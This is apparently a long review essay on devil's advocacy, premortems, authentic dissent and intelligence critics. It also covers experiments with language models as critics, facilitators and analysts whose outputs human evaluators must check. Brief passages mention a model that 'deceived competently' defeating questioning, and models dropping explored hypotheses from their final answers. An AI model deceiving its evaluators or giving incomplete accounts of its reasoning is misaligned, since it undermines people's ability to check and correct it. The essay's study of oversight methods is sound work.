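For someone who reads AI outputs, the "expert" condition in some of these experiments is a closer parallel than consensus, because the favoured view comes from outside the group. In this condition, people receive a specialist's proposal and then make their own decision. In one such experiment, described in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, participants received an expert's analysis of a company, a devil's advocate treatment or a dialectical inquiry, either in writing or on video, and then produced their own strategies.

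Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that devil's advocacy worked better than expert advice alone, but found no clear advantage for dialectical inquiry. The finding on devil's advocacy is the most encouraging result for evaluators in this research. However, the average benefit depends on how often the experts in the experiments deserved the criticism, and an AI system may deserve it much more or less often.

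### Whether the critic has to mean it

In all of these experiments, the critics argued because somebody had told them to. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and several colleagues tested whether this matters. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design of an early experiment. Each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. The third either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed this dissent was the person's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted the thoughts and coded each as the participant's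 own or a paraphrase of what others had said.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that role-played dissent mainly led people to think of further support for their initial view. A second experiment measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions. It compared authentic dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with the position they were arguing, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. Authentic dissent worked better than all three.

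In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending, but that a person who truly believes something different stimulates their thinking.

Another explanation is that sincere dissent is evidence that the group is wrong. Suppose a group is 80% sure of its conclusion, and one colleague would sincerely disagree in 60% of the cases where the group is wrong and 20% of those where it is right. The colleague's dissent then has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability that the group is wrong from 20% to 43%, before anyone has heard the colleague's arguments. An appointed critic's objection, like any instructed advocate's, has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 20%. It would therefore be reasonable to pay more attention to the colleague.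 But this cannot fully explain Nemeth's results, because one of the devil's advocates was known to hold the dissenting view and still had less effect. Being asked to argue seems to reduce the effect of dissent even when it is sincere.

These experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, not whether they reached the right answer, so they show that authentic dissent is more stimulating but not that it is more accurate. Authentic dissent is also harder to arrange than an appointed critic, since a manager cannot order anyone to disagree sincerely. But if team members already write down their opinions before a discussion so that they can be averaged, anyone who doubts the favoured answer should probably make the case against it.

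### The premortem

In a premortem, everyone criticises the plan, so no one person has to play the critic in front of the others. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, tells the team that the project has already failed and asks what went wrong, whereas an ordinary critique session asks what might go wrong. Members separately write down their reasons for the failure, including any they would usually be too polite to mention. They then take turns reading one out, starting with the project manager, until every reason has been listed, and the manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

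Collins points out in *The premortem* that the evidence for this popular method is thin. In a 1989 experiment, participants who imagined that an event had already happened gave about 30% more reasons for it. The researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good, but Klein cites the experiment as showing that the exercise makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons.

Later studies mostly measured confidence. In one that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. A premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or cons alone. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) used a university's plan to give people five days to change their email passwords after a possible security breach. Among 53 students, confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task.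 A second experiment, with 43 students, found no significant difference between doing a premortem alone and in a group. Each study used only one plan, so neither can show whether a premortem improves discernment.

The best available test is probably a 2016 study by Gallop and colleagues, which Collins also summarises. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. The teams had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact with a proximity fuse, which detonates near a target. An expert panel then scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method had produced them. A risk counted as high quality if it scored above 70 on both.

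The premortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious problems, and the premortem teams were also better at identifying those. This is the closest thing to a measure of accuracy in the premortem research, because the problems had really occurred. However, 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams. Counting real problems also doesn't penalize false alarms, so a team could score higher just by listing more risks.

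The largest set of studies is less favourable. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, tested 2,345 people who were predicting basketball or fantasy football results, setting themselves health goals or solving anagrams. A premortem reduced overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people also blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. Similarly, an evaluator who imagines that an AI's answer has turned out to be wrong could blame the system's data, perhaps correctly, but overlook a mistake they can fix themselves, such as not opening the report it cited.

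### An official critic in Israeli intelligence

Israel created a permanent devil's advocate office after its military intelligence failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973. The office reviews the work of the intelligence directorate's research division. Its head, a colonel for most of the office's history, reports directly to the directorate's director. The office is nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for "the opposite appears to be true".

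Devil's advocates have sometimes been right without changing the outcome. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The crew had not activated the ship's anti-missile system because naval intelligence did not believe that Hezbollah had such weapons. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's advocacy and cyber security* recounts that the devil's advocate had argued from the available reports that Hezbollah did have Iranian missiles that could hit ships.

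The office also disagreed with the prevailing view before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, its head sent decision-makers written warnings on 21 and 26 September and repeated them at meetings on 26 and 27 September. Most of the leadership believed that Hamas was deterred, but the officer argued that it would soon start a confrontation because of progress towards normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia and signs of recovery in the Palestinian Authority. This account comes from a letter that the officer wrote after the attack. The officer apparently did not specify what form the confrontation would take, so even a commander who believed the warnings would have had to guess how to prepare.

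The officer seems to have believed the warning, which made it authentic dissent. But it came from an office whose job is to disagree, so recipients could easily take it for routine. An official critic can reduce this problem by recording how strongly it believes each objection and by sometimes reporting that it agrees with the analysts.

Appointing a critic also did little to make other people speak up. In *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), the historian Uri Bar-Joseph says that many people in military intelligence warned of the danger in 1973, but its chief ignored them. In 2023, most of the directorate was wrong, and Bar-Joseph describes "intolerable conformity" at the top of the military. Some warnings still came from below, including from soldiers who watched the border. An official devil's advocate may even make it easier for colleagues to leave disagreement to someone else, but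 one case cannot show this.

*Intelligence Supervision*, a review by the Israeli research institute INSS of a 2023 history of the office, describes less dramatic difficulties. Constant criticism strains relations with the analysts, who may then leave the critics out of discussions. The critics often don't know everything the analysts have said and done. They also struggle to attack assessments that are too vague or that mix several arguments together, which is a good reason to make analysts write down clear hypotheses first. The history, by three writers with intelligence experience, finds that the office is most effective when the head of military intelligence trusts the person who runs it. Its standard for success is whether the office encourages competition between interpretations, so the office could succeed even if its assessments were always wrong.

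The well-known cases in which a critic was right but ignored don't show how often such critics are wrong. A fair assessment would need a record of every objection the office has made in fifty years and what happened after each one.

A rival-team exercise in the United States shows that a critic can be badly wrong. In 1976, the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to reassess Soviet strategic aims using the agency's own intelligence. The organisers chose people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the CIA did. Team B predicted that the Soviet Union might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. The team also found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, and suggested that the Soviets might therefore have deployed one already.

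Heuer was right that a lack of visible signs does not rule out deception, but it is evidence for deception only if the signs are more likely to be missing when someone is hiding something. Team B's members were authentic dissenters with full access to the evidence, but that was not enough to make them accurate.

### How a critic might help

Critics may supply information the group lacks. Groups often fail to share what their individual members know. Collins's *Improving deliberation* cites a 1995 experiment in which publicly labelling members as experts helped bring out unshared information. In another experiment, 135 three-person groups had to choose the best of four job candidates, and no member had enough information to identify that candidate alone. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members initially disagreed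 did better, even when none of them favoured the right candidate, and better still when one member favoured the right candidate.

This is some of the best evidence that dissent helps, because the task had a correct answer. But the members disagreed sincerely and held different information. The members of a team reviewing an AI's report have usually all read the same text. A devil's advocate who has read nothing else can point out gaps in the argument but cannot know what the AI left out, so the critic needs access to other records and time to read them.

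Critics may also need technical skills they lack. In *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch military intelligence*, Claver, who holds that position, thinks the post's long-term value depends partly on its holder learning enough to review complex, data-driven systems.

A critic may also make it easier for others to disagree. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth, after a group of actors had unanimously given an obviously wrong answer. Participants went along with the actors about 37% of the time. When one actor instead chose an even worse line, participants made errors only 9% of the time. That actor gave them no useful information, so the break in unanimity itself helped. Participants didn't know the dissent was staged, so an openly appointed devil's advocate may have less effect. Permission to criticise can also help without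 an appointed critic. In an experiment in the United States and France, groups encouraged to debate and criticise generally produced more ideas than groups that followed the usual brainstorming rule against criticism.

This could help a team whose members privately doubt an AI's recommendation but assume everyone else accepts it. It can do little for an evaluator who works alone and finds the AI's argument convincing, because that evaluator has no unspoken doubts to bring out. It would also help only if the doubts were mostly justified. Asch's participants could see the right answer for themselves, but an evaluator checking a medical recommendation often cannot.

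The remaining possibility is that a critic simply makes people think more. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026), 45 design students reviewed their own plans for a city website. Those who faced an AI critic reported more reconsideration than those who reflected freely, but so did those who followed written prompts to consider conflicts between the people affected. A critic may therefore be unnecessary if good questions have a similar effect, although the students' own reports don't show that their judgement improved.

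More thinking can also make matters worse, since Nemeth's participants responded to role-played dissent by finding more support for what they already believed. This would help evaluators who had rejected a wrong AI answer, but those the AI had already persuaded might answer the devil's advocate by repeating the AI's arguments and become more confident in a wrong conclusion. A team could reduce this risk by bringing in the critic before anyone reads the AI's case, or by having the critic choose a factual claim for the team to check instead of debating the conclusion.

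## Language models as devil's advocates and as analysts

A language model can play devil's advocate in every meeting for very little money and without the social strain a person might face in that role. It can also fill in an ACH matrix in seconds, which removes one of the main practical objections to the technique. Researchers have tried models in both roles. The experiment closest to an evaluator's problem dates from 2024 and used a model that is now very old.

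### A critic of AI predictions

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 120 small groups to predict which defendants would commit another crime within two years. Members first made their own predictions. They then saw a prediction from an AI system called RiskComp, discussed the case by text chat and voted. The majority vote decided the group's prediction.

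The researchers deliberately made RiskComp flawed by removing Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences from its training data, so it did badly on people like them. Participants had no way of knowing this. They saw RiskComp get six of eight practice cases right, but none of those cases involved the excluded kind of defendant. In the cases that the groups then judged, RiskComp was right about 62.5% of the time on the kinds of defendant in its training data and about 37.5% of the time on the excluded kind, or about 56% overall.

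GPT-3.5 played the devil's advocate in four versions. It challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the view that most of the group held at the start, and it either posted three short questions before the discussion or took part throughout. The interactive version replied to a participant's message only if it contained an analysis of the case that agreed with the view under challenge.

Of the four critics tested, including those that challenged the group's majority, only the interactive critic of RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no critic. The gain was 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). That is at most about 7 percentage points, or roughly half a case out of eight, because the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong outcome cannot exceed 50 points. The evidence for this gain is also weak. With four comparisons, the chance that at least one would reach p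 < 0.05 by luck is nearly one in five if the comparisons are independent.

The results on reliance are less encouraging. No version of the critic significantly reduced the groups' acceptance of RiskComp's wrong predictions, although there was weak evidence that interactive critics did better than those that only asked opening questions (p = 0.063). Accuracy improved mainly for the familiar kinds of defendant, not for those on whom RiskComp performed worst. The critic had RiskComp's prediction but no information about its training. In one group it asked whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, which was the right question, but nobody in the group could have known the answer.

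Participants disliked the critic's effect on their discussions. Groups with RiskComp's interactive critic wrote about 200 more words than groups without a critic, yet their members rated their own performance lowest of all and found their teammates' information less useful. The interactive critic was the only version that helped, but an organisation that chose a critic by users' ratings of their own performance would probably reject it.

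RiskComp gave a prediction without arguing for it, so the experiment tested a defence against automation bias, not against persuasion. GPT-3.5 also argued poorly. It sometimes repeated itself until people stopped listening, and one participant advised the others to "Let the devil dance by its own". A current model would argue far better, which could make it more helpful or more misleading.

### Critics of people's own ideas

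Two of the same researchers later worked on a study that found a much larger effect. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. The right choice was the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings. Each candidate had ten ratings, of which four were shown to the whole group and two more to each member privately. Each member's own information pointed to a different candidate, so groups had to pool what they knew.

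In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the chat. After new messages, it scored three possible actions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, encouraging a quiet member to speak, and playing devil's advocate when the group agreed too easily. It took the highest-scoring action if its score was above 70. It had no information about the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. In some of these groups, members shared GPT-5 as a facilitator, while in others it messaged each member privately.

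The model played devil's advocate against the group's emerging consensus. Without the model, 15 of 46 groups (33%) unanimously chose the right candidate, compared with 26 of 46 (57%) with it, whether the messages were shared or private. The groups received no AI recommendation, so the study cannot show whether people relied on AI more appropriately.

The study also cannot show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because most participants received a devil's advocate message, nearly all received a summary, and no comparison group received only one of the two. It also counts a group as wrong if even one member dissents. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously and wrote about 60% more messages of agreement, so some of the improvement may be extra agreement in groups where most members would have chosen correctly anyway. More agreement is an odd result for a devil's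 advocate, and the summaries may explain it.

Better sharing of information explains only part of the result. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings of the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Groups with private messages revealed 1.9, not a significant improvement, but they chose correctly just as often as groups with a shared facilitator. Córdova and colleagues suggest that the private messages helped people make better use of what they heard, but they cannot confirm this from their data.

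This kind of facilitator would suit a team whose members know different things about an AI's recommendation. For example, an engineer may have seen the system fail before, while an accountant knows that one of its figures is out of date.

In Han and Martelaro's experiment, designers worked alone and an AI critic challenged their own proposals for a city website. It posted two rounds of four objections, each from the perspective of someone the design would affect, such as an older resident without a smartphone. Designers with the critic edited an average of 1.9 of their ideas, compared with 1.6 for those with written prompts and 0.5 for those who reflected without help. The difference between the critic and the prompts was not significant. The study did not measure accuracy or reliance on AI advice, and a website proposal has no single right answer.

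The designers could mark ideas they did not want the agent to challenge further, and 11 of the 15 did so. Several protected their plans to use a chatbot or other AI. People may well protect the beliefs that most need testing, so a critic for evaluators should probably not have this option. Some designers also felt more confident because their ideas had been "tested". But the model had invented the objections, and Han and Martelaro warn that surviving them is no substitute for asking real residents.

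### Models that apply the techniques themselves

Early attempts to use models as analysts went badly. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues, 2024) tested models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on fictional cases from analyst training, in which clues to a plot are scattered across dozens of reports. The models tended to summarise the reports and miss the plot. Adding a memory that linked related evidence helped them organise the reports, but their reasoning remained superficial.

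In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models and gave them structured analytic techniques to use. Their benchmark, HypoArena, contains 988 cases. Each began as a finished document, such as a scientific paper, an accident report or a company's account of a computer failure. A model removed the conclusions and causal explanations and kept the facts. The tested models then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating. For instance, if the facts were a burst of server errors and some incomplete logs, a good answer might propose a memory leak and, as a separate possibility, two programs each waiting for the other.

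Every model did the task first directly and then with a library of 12 analytic skills, adapted from the manual by Heuer and Pherson. The library includes ACH, devil's advocacy, an assumptions check and the premortem. The model chose which skills to use and passed the results of each one to the next. Another model then compared pairs of answers to the same case, judging how well the hypotheses fitted the facts, how much they covered and how useful they would be to an investigator. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the researchers turned its verdicts into ratings like those of chess players. The best model was rated more than 360 points above the worst.

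The skills raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, and the average change was almost zero. However, the changes differed clearly between two kinds of case. The table gives the change in rating for six of the models and the average for all 15, calculated from Zhong and colleagues' published ratings.

| Model | Change on scientific cases | Change on finance, computer failures and accidents |
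|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +33 | +144 |
| GLM-5.1 | −34 | +72 |
| GPT-5.4 | −11 | +24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +4 | +11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −54 | −34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −101 | −15 |
| Average of all 15 | −25 | +25 |

The skills lowered the ratings of 12 of the 15 models on scientific cases and raised the ratings of 11 on the other cases. The most likely explanation is that the scientific cases asked for a single hypothesis, while the others allowed any number. Several of these techniques are meant to widen the range of possibilities, which is of little use when a model can submit only one. The techniques also come from intelligence work, which is more like accident investigation than biology research. Stronger models did not benefit consistently more or less than weaker ones.

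Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' working and found that a model would explore several good explanations and then leave most of them out of its final answer. In the trial with fifty analysts, some likewise reached conclusions that did not match their own matrices. A simple precaution is to ask the model which hypotheses it discarded and why.

The benchmark cannot show whether ACH itself helped, because the models could combine it with anything else in the library. The benchmark's version of ACH keeps the rule of preferring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, so a model that follows this rule faithfully will have the same problems as the analysts.

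A higher rating does not mean that the hypotheses were true, either. The researchers entered a set of hypotheses drawn from the experts' finished documents as an anonymous competitor, and it came fourth, behind three of the models. Those models may have had better ideas than the experts, or the judge may have given higher ratings to hypotheses that read well. Human specialists ranked the models in nearly the same order as the judge, but they too compared the hypotheses without testing them. The reported check with a second model as judge covers only the answers written without the skills.

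This is a serious limitation for an evaluator, who needs to know which hypothesis is right. A neat ACH matrix may make an AI's wrong answer more convincing. An experiment could test this by showing people the same correct and incorrect answers with and without a matrix, then comparing how well they distinguished the correct answers from the incorrect ones.

### Asking a model whether it could be wrong

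The simplest form of AI criticism is to ask the model that gave the answer a single question. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) adapts this question from research on human judgement, which found that people make better estimates after considering why their first one might be mistaken. Hills put the question to ChatGPT-4o after it gave three kinds of flawed answer.

When ChatGPT had to assign words to "Sara" or "John", it gave Sara the words about home and family and John the ones about work. When asked whether it could be wrong, it pointed out that it had followed gender stereotypes. It also answered a multiple-choice question about a disease of the Glianorex, an organ that does not exist, although "I don't know" was one of the options. When asked whether that answer could be wrong, it noted that the disease appeared to be fictional. It described the "too much choice" effect, in which people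 with many options struggle to choose, without mentioning that an analysis of 50 experiments had found an average effect of virtually zero. It brought up the controversy when asked whether it could be wrong.

Hills repeated each demonstration more than ten times and also tried models from three other companies, with similar results. This shows that a model can contain relevant knowledge that its first answer leaves out. But all three demonstrations began with a flawed answer, so they cannot show how often the question leads a model to cast doubt on a good one. In the Sara and Glianorex examples, ChatGPT began its reply by agreeing that it could be wrong. If a model says this after every answer, the admission has a likelihood ratio of one and should not change a reader's confidence in the answer.

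Suppose that the model raises a serious objection to 90% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and an objection raises the probability of an error from 20% to only 27%. The details of the objection are more useful because an evaluator can check them, by looking up whether the Glianorex exists or reading the analysis of the 50 experiments. Either check would be much stronger evidence than the fact that the model objected.

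Hills also recommends repeating the question, because some biases emerge only after several rounds. It is hard to know when to stop, since a model can probably keep producing objections indefinitely, and a long list of them is weak evidence that the original answer was wrong.

### How independent an AI critic is

A critic is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the system it criticises. Two models from the same company may have learned from much of the same text through similar training, so they may have learned the same falsehoods or overlook the same flaws. Hills's demonstrations suggest that a model can catch some errors even in its own work, especially when it left out relevant information it had learned. It is much less likely to catch an error that comes from something it learned wrongly.

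In a hypothetical example, the original system is wrong 20% of the time. The critic gives its honest opinion of each answer and wrongly objects to 20% of the correct ones. An independent critic would catch 70% of the errors. If half the errors come from blind spots that both models have, the critic misses those and catches 70% of the rest, or 35% of the total.

| | Independent critic | Critic that shares half the blind spots |
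|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 70% | 35% |
| Probability of an error if the critic objects | 47% | 30% |
| Probability of an error if the critic does not object | 9% | 17% |

The last row is probably the most important, because evaluators are likely to treat a critic's silence as permission to go ahead. The probability of an error starts at 20% and falls by more than half when the independent critic is silent, but barely falls when the other critic is. The two silences look the same to the evaluator.

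The table also applies only if the critic is free to agree. Chiang and colleagues instructed their critic to always challenge its target, so the mere fact that it objected carried no information. It would be better to instruct the critic to answer the question before seeing the original answer, then report any disagreement and the evidence for it. This is closer to authentic dissent than devil's advocacy is, although it is hard to establish whether a model is sincere.

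Using a different company's model as the critic should help, but independence is not enough if the critic lacks the necessary information. GPT-3.5 had almost nothing in common with RiskComp, a statistical model trained only on defendants' records, yet it could not reliably identify RiskComp's weak spot. A description of RiskComp's training data might have helped it more than better arguments.

A persuasive critic can also talk people out of correct answers, because AI-written objections, like AI recommendations, can persuade people whether or not they are accurate. A critic that improves decisions with a weak system can therefore reduce accuracy when the system is usually right. Suppose an evaluator normally accepts every yes-or-no answer from a system that is right 90 times out of 100, and a critic persuades the evaluator to reverse half of the ten wrong answers and a tenth of the 90 right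 ones. The evaluator gains five correct decisions and loses nine, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%, even though the critic is five times as persuasive when it is right. With a system as poor as RiskComp, the same critic would raise accuracy from 56% to about 72%.

Chiang and colleagues provide a little direct evidence on this. None of their critics significantly reduced the groups' acceptance of RiskComp's correct predictions, and the one that asked opening questions about RiskComp may have increased it (p = 0.062). This is only partly reassuring, since GPT-3.5 was not very persuasive. The designers studied by Han and Martelaro did not accept everything the agent said, and labelled about a quarter of its objections "not useful". But Han and Martelaro worry that people may treat the objections as a to-do list instead of weighing them as evidence.

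Before adopting a critic, an organisation can measure both problems using a mix of past AI answers that it already knows to be right or wrong. It can count how many of the wrong answers each candidate critic catches, then show the criticism to staff and count how often they abandon a correct answer.

### What intelligence services tell their analysts

American guidance makes people responsible for what they do with AI outputs but gives little detail on how they should check them. *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025, later amended), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, makes staff accountable for any analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings. It also requires agencies to tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy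 or operational needs prevent this.

The directive's policy section does not name any structured technique. It leaves bias in analysis to ICD 203, the general directive on analytic standards, and calls for AI systems to allow staff to meet those standards, which include considering alternatives. This approach is reasonable but limited, because an analyst who is convinced by an AI's finding gains little from being able to reject it.

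A separate standard sets out how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reports and generative AI services, according to MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines*. Good citations could help a reader notice that two reports with the same conclusion relied on the same model, and so avoid counting one opinion twice.

Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in a CIA journal, warns that AI may push analysts towards the most common interpretation, which would work against standards that value dissent, devil's advocacy and structured techniques. Pfaff also thinks analysts short of time may accept AI text uncritically. *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that agencies need to define what objectivity means for AI-enabled analysis, and that analysts must be able to explain to decision-makers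 why these tools deserve confidence.

Hoodline's *CIA Taps AI Office Mates To Help Spies Sift Secrets Faster* (2026) reports that in April the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans for AI to help draft key judgements and to compare drafts with the agency's standards, while people make the final decisions. If one model does both jobs, it may well repeat errors from the draft when checking it. The agency could reduce this risk by using a different model for the check and testing it first on drafts with known faults.

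## Showing evaluators the AI's arguments for both answers

One method gives the evaluator the AI's best case for each possible answer before asking for a decision. This is more even-handed than using an AI critic, which attacks one answer. The idea comes from a finding in psychology that people judge evidence more fairly if they imagine it supporting the opposite conclusion.

### Considering the opposite

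In one experiment, people with strong views on the death penalty read evidence about whether it deters murder. Supporters and opponents both became more extreme, whichever way the evidence pointed. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) then compared two remedies. They asked some participants to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror, and others to consider at each step whether they would have rated a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. According to Stafford (2017), in *How to overcome bias*, the instruction to be objective had no effect, while considering the opposite removed the bias completely.

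In a parallel experiment, Lord and colleagues studied how people test their first impressions of someone's personality. Across the two experiments, which had 150 participants in total, they prompted people to consider the opposite either with explicit instructions or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. The materials are more like showing an AI's second argument, because the reader doesn't have to think of the alternative unaided.

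These experiments measured bias, not accuracy, so whether the strategy would help evaluators depends largely on why it works. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of ways to reduce biased judgement, lists three possible explanations. People may split the difference between the two possibilities, they may feel less certain and retreat to the middle, or they may judge each possibility by how easily they can imagine it. The first two would make an evaluator trust both right and wrong answers less, without helping them tell the two apart. The third is hardly safer, because a language model can make either answer easy to imagine.

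The review nevertheless calls the strategy widely successful, and some of the evidence concerns accuracy. People estimating quantities, such as the weight of a grand piano, did better when they averaged their own guess with that of an imagined person who disagreed with them. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*, people trained to think in opposites were more likely to solve a puzzle about a hidden rule. Effects can also be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had started from a high score for a supplier estimated a 68% chance of using it again after considering the opposite, compared with 74% without the exercise. Some of their other ratings did not change.

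### Reading both arguments before questioning the model

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested the idea on AI answers. In their Study 1, 192 people each answered four hard two-option questions with help from a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with one question on each. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand, and they chose each person's four so that its own guess was right on exactly three. The researchers told participants only that the model was right most of the time.

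Participants first gave a probability for each answer without help. Half then read an argument the model had written for each answer. Everyone then questioned the model freely, for about seven minutes per question including any reading time, and gave final probabilities. They could not look anything up. The instructions taught them interrogation tactics, such as asking about specific facts and restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

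| | Final accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Read both arguments first | 73% | 69–77% |
| Did not read them | 69% | 65–73% |
| The model's own guesses | 75% | fixed by design |

Participants had been right 55% of the time on their own, so the model helped them, but they would have been right more often if they had always accepted its guess. Those who didn't see the arguments were significantly less accurate than the model. Those who read them were also less accurate than the model, but that difference could be due to chance. None of the planned tests showed that the arguments improved accuracy or raised the probability people assigned to the right answer.

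Reading the arguments for both answers made people defer less to the model. Recchia and colleagues measured this in log-odds, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. People who had read both arguments moved towards the model's guess by 1.07 on average, and the others moved by 1.60. Someone who started undecided, at 50%, would end at 74% after a move of 1.07 and at 83% after a move of 1.60.

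An exploratory analysis found that readers who saw arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model's guess was wrong (p < 0.001), with no matching loss when it was right. The model guessed wrong on a quarter of the questions, and the overall difference in accuracy was four points. If the arguments had no effect when the model was right, the gain when it was wrong was roughly 16 points. A 25-point gain when the model was wrong and a 3-point loss when it was right would produce the same overall difference. The larger gain fits the reported p-value better, because a 16-point difference between groups of this size would give a p-value of about 0.02. The study could not have detected a 3-point loss.

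Even so, participants ended up with the right answer in only 72 of the 192 cases (38%) where the model's guess was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read those 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from the model's replies. Successful questioning therefore led to the right answer in about a fifth of the 192 cases. It also depended on GPT-3.5 contradicting itself, which a model would do less often if its false answers were consistent or if it deceived competently.

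Reading both arguments made people's probabilities worse as measured by the Brier score, on which lower is better. They scored 0.376, compared with 0.329 in the other group. The researchers attribute this to the other group's greater trust in the model, which was usually right. With a less reliable model, the result might reverse. But here the technique would have slightly disadvantaged someone using the probabilities to decide, for example, whether to order another medical test.

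Offering some participants a £6 bonus for good interrogation strategies made no difference. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each person's strategy on 72 new questions. No one's strategy raised its accuracy by the ten points needed for the bonus, though one came close at 84.9%. That person had very long conversations, which may simply have given the model more room to reconsider.

The results contrast with a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people whose final answers were wrong had exchanged more messages with the model than those whose answers were right (an average of 5.6 compared with 4.5). Harder questions may have prompted longer conversations, but the pattern also fits a strategy of answering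 when you know and deferring to the model when you don't. This strategy works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

### Researching the model's answer online

In Study 2, participants had far more time and could use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 UK freelancers to answer 48 questions each on law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each question, participants gave an initial probability and read a long answer from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. They then had about 20 minutes to research the question online. Half also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they look into.

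One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Its guidance sensibly gave top priority to looking up those two words. But experts judged only about 40% of all its suggestions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, and the suggestions had the same blind spots as the answer because the same model wrote both.

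The guidance did not help. People with it were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, with no clear difference between the groups. In the first and larger of two recruitment waves, the group with guidance did slightly but significantly worse (72% compared with 74%). In the second wave, participants earned $15 for each correct answer and the difference disappeared, perhaps because they researched harder or because there were only 39 of them.

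After their research, participants in both groups had become more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. They may have become surer of its conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims, even though a wrong answer about surgery can contain a dozen true statements about anatomy. Evaluators can counter this by looking up the claims that would be false if the other answer were right.

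At 20 minutes a question, each participant spent around 16 hours on research and finished about as accurate as someone who accepted every answer unread. Ten other people did the same task with web searches and no AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main study, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer holds good researchers back, but their results are a reason to let an organisation's best checkers research a question before they see the AI's answer.

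### When the technique pays

Suppose that an AI is right with probability p. A technique raises the evaluator's accuracy by g when the AI is wrong and lowers it by l when the AI is right. Wrong answers make up a share 1 − p of the total and right answers a share p, so:

net gain in accuracy = (1 − p)g − pl

The technique helps overall if g ÷ l is greater than p ÷ (1 − p). At p = 75%, the gain on wrong answers has to be more than 3 times the loss on right ones, and at p = 95%, more than 19 times. The table applies the formula to the two readings of Study 1 and to the invented evaluator from earlier who came to trust everything less.

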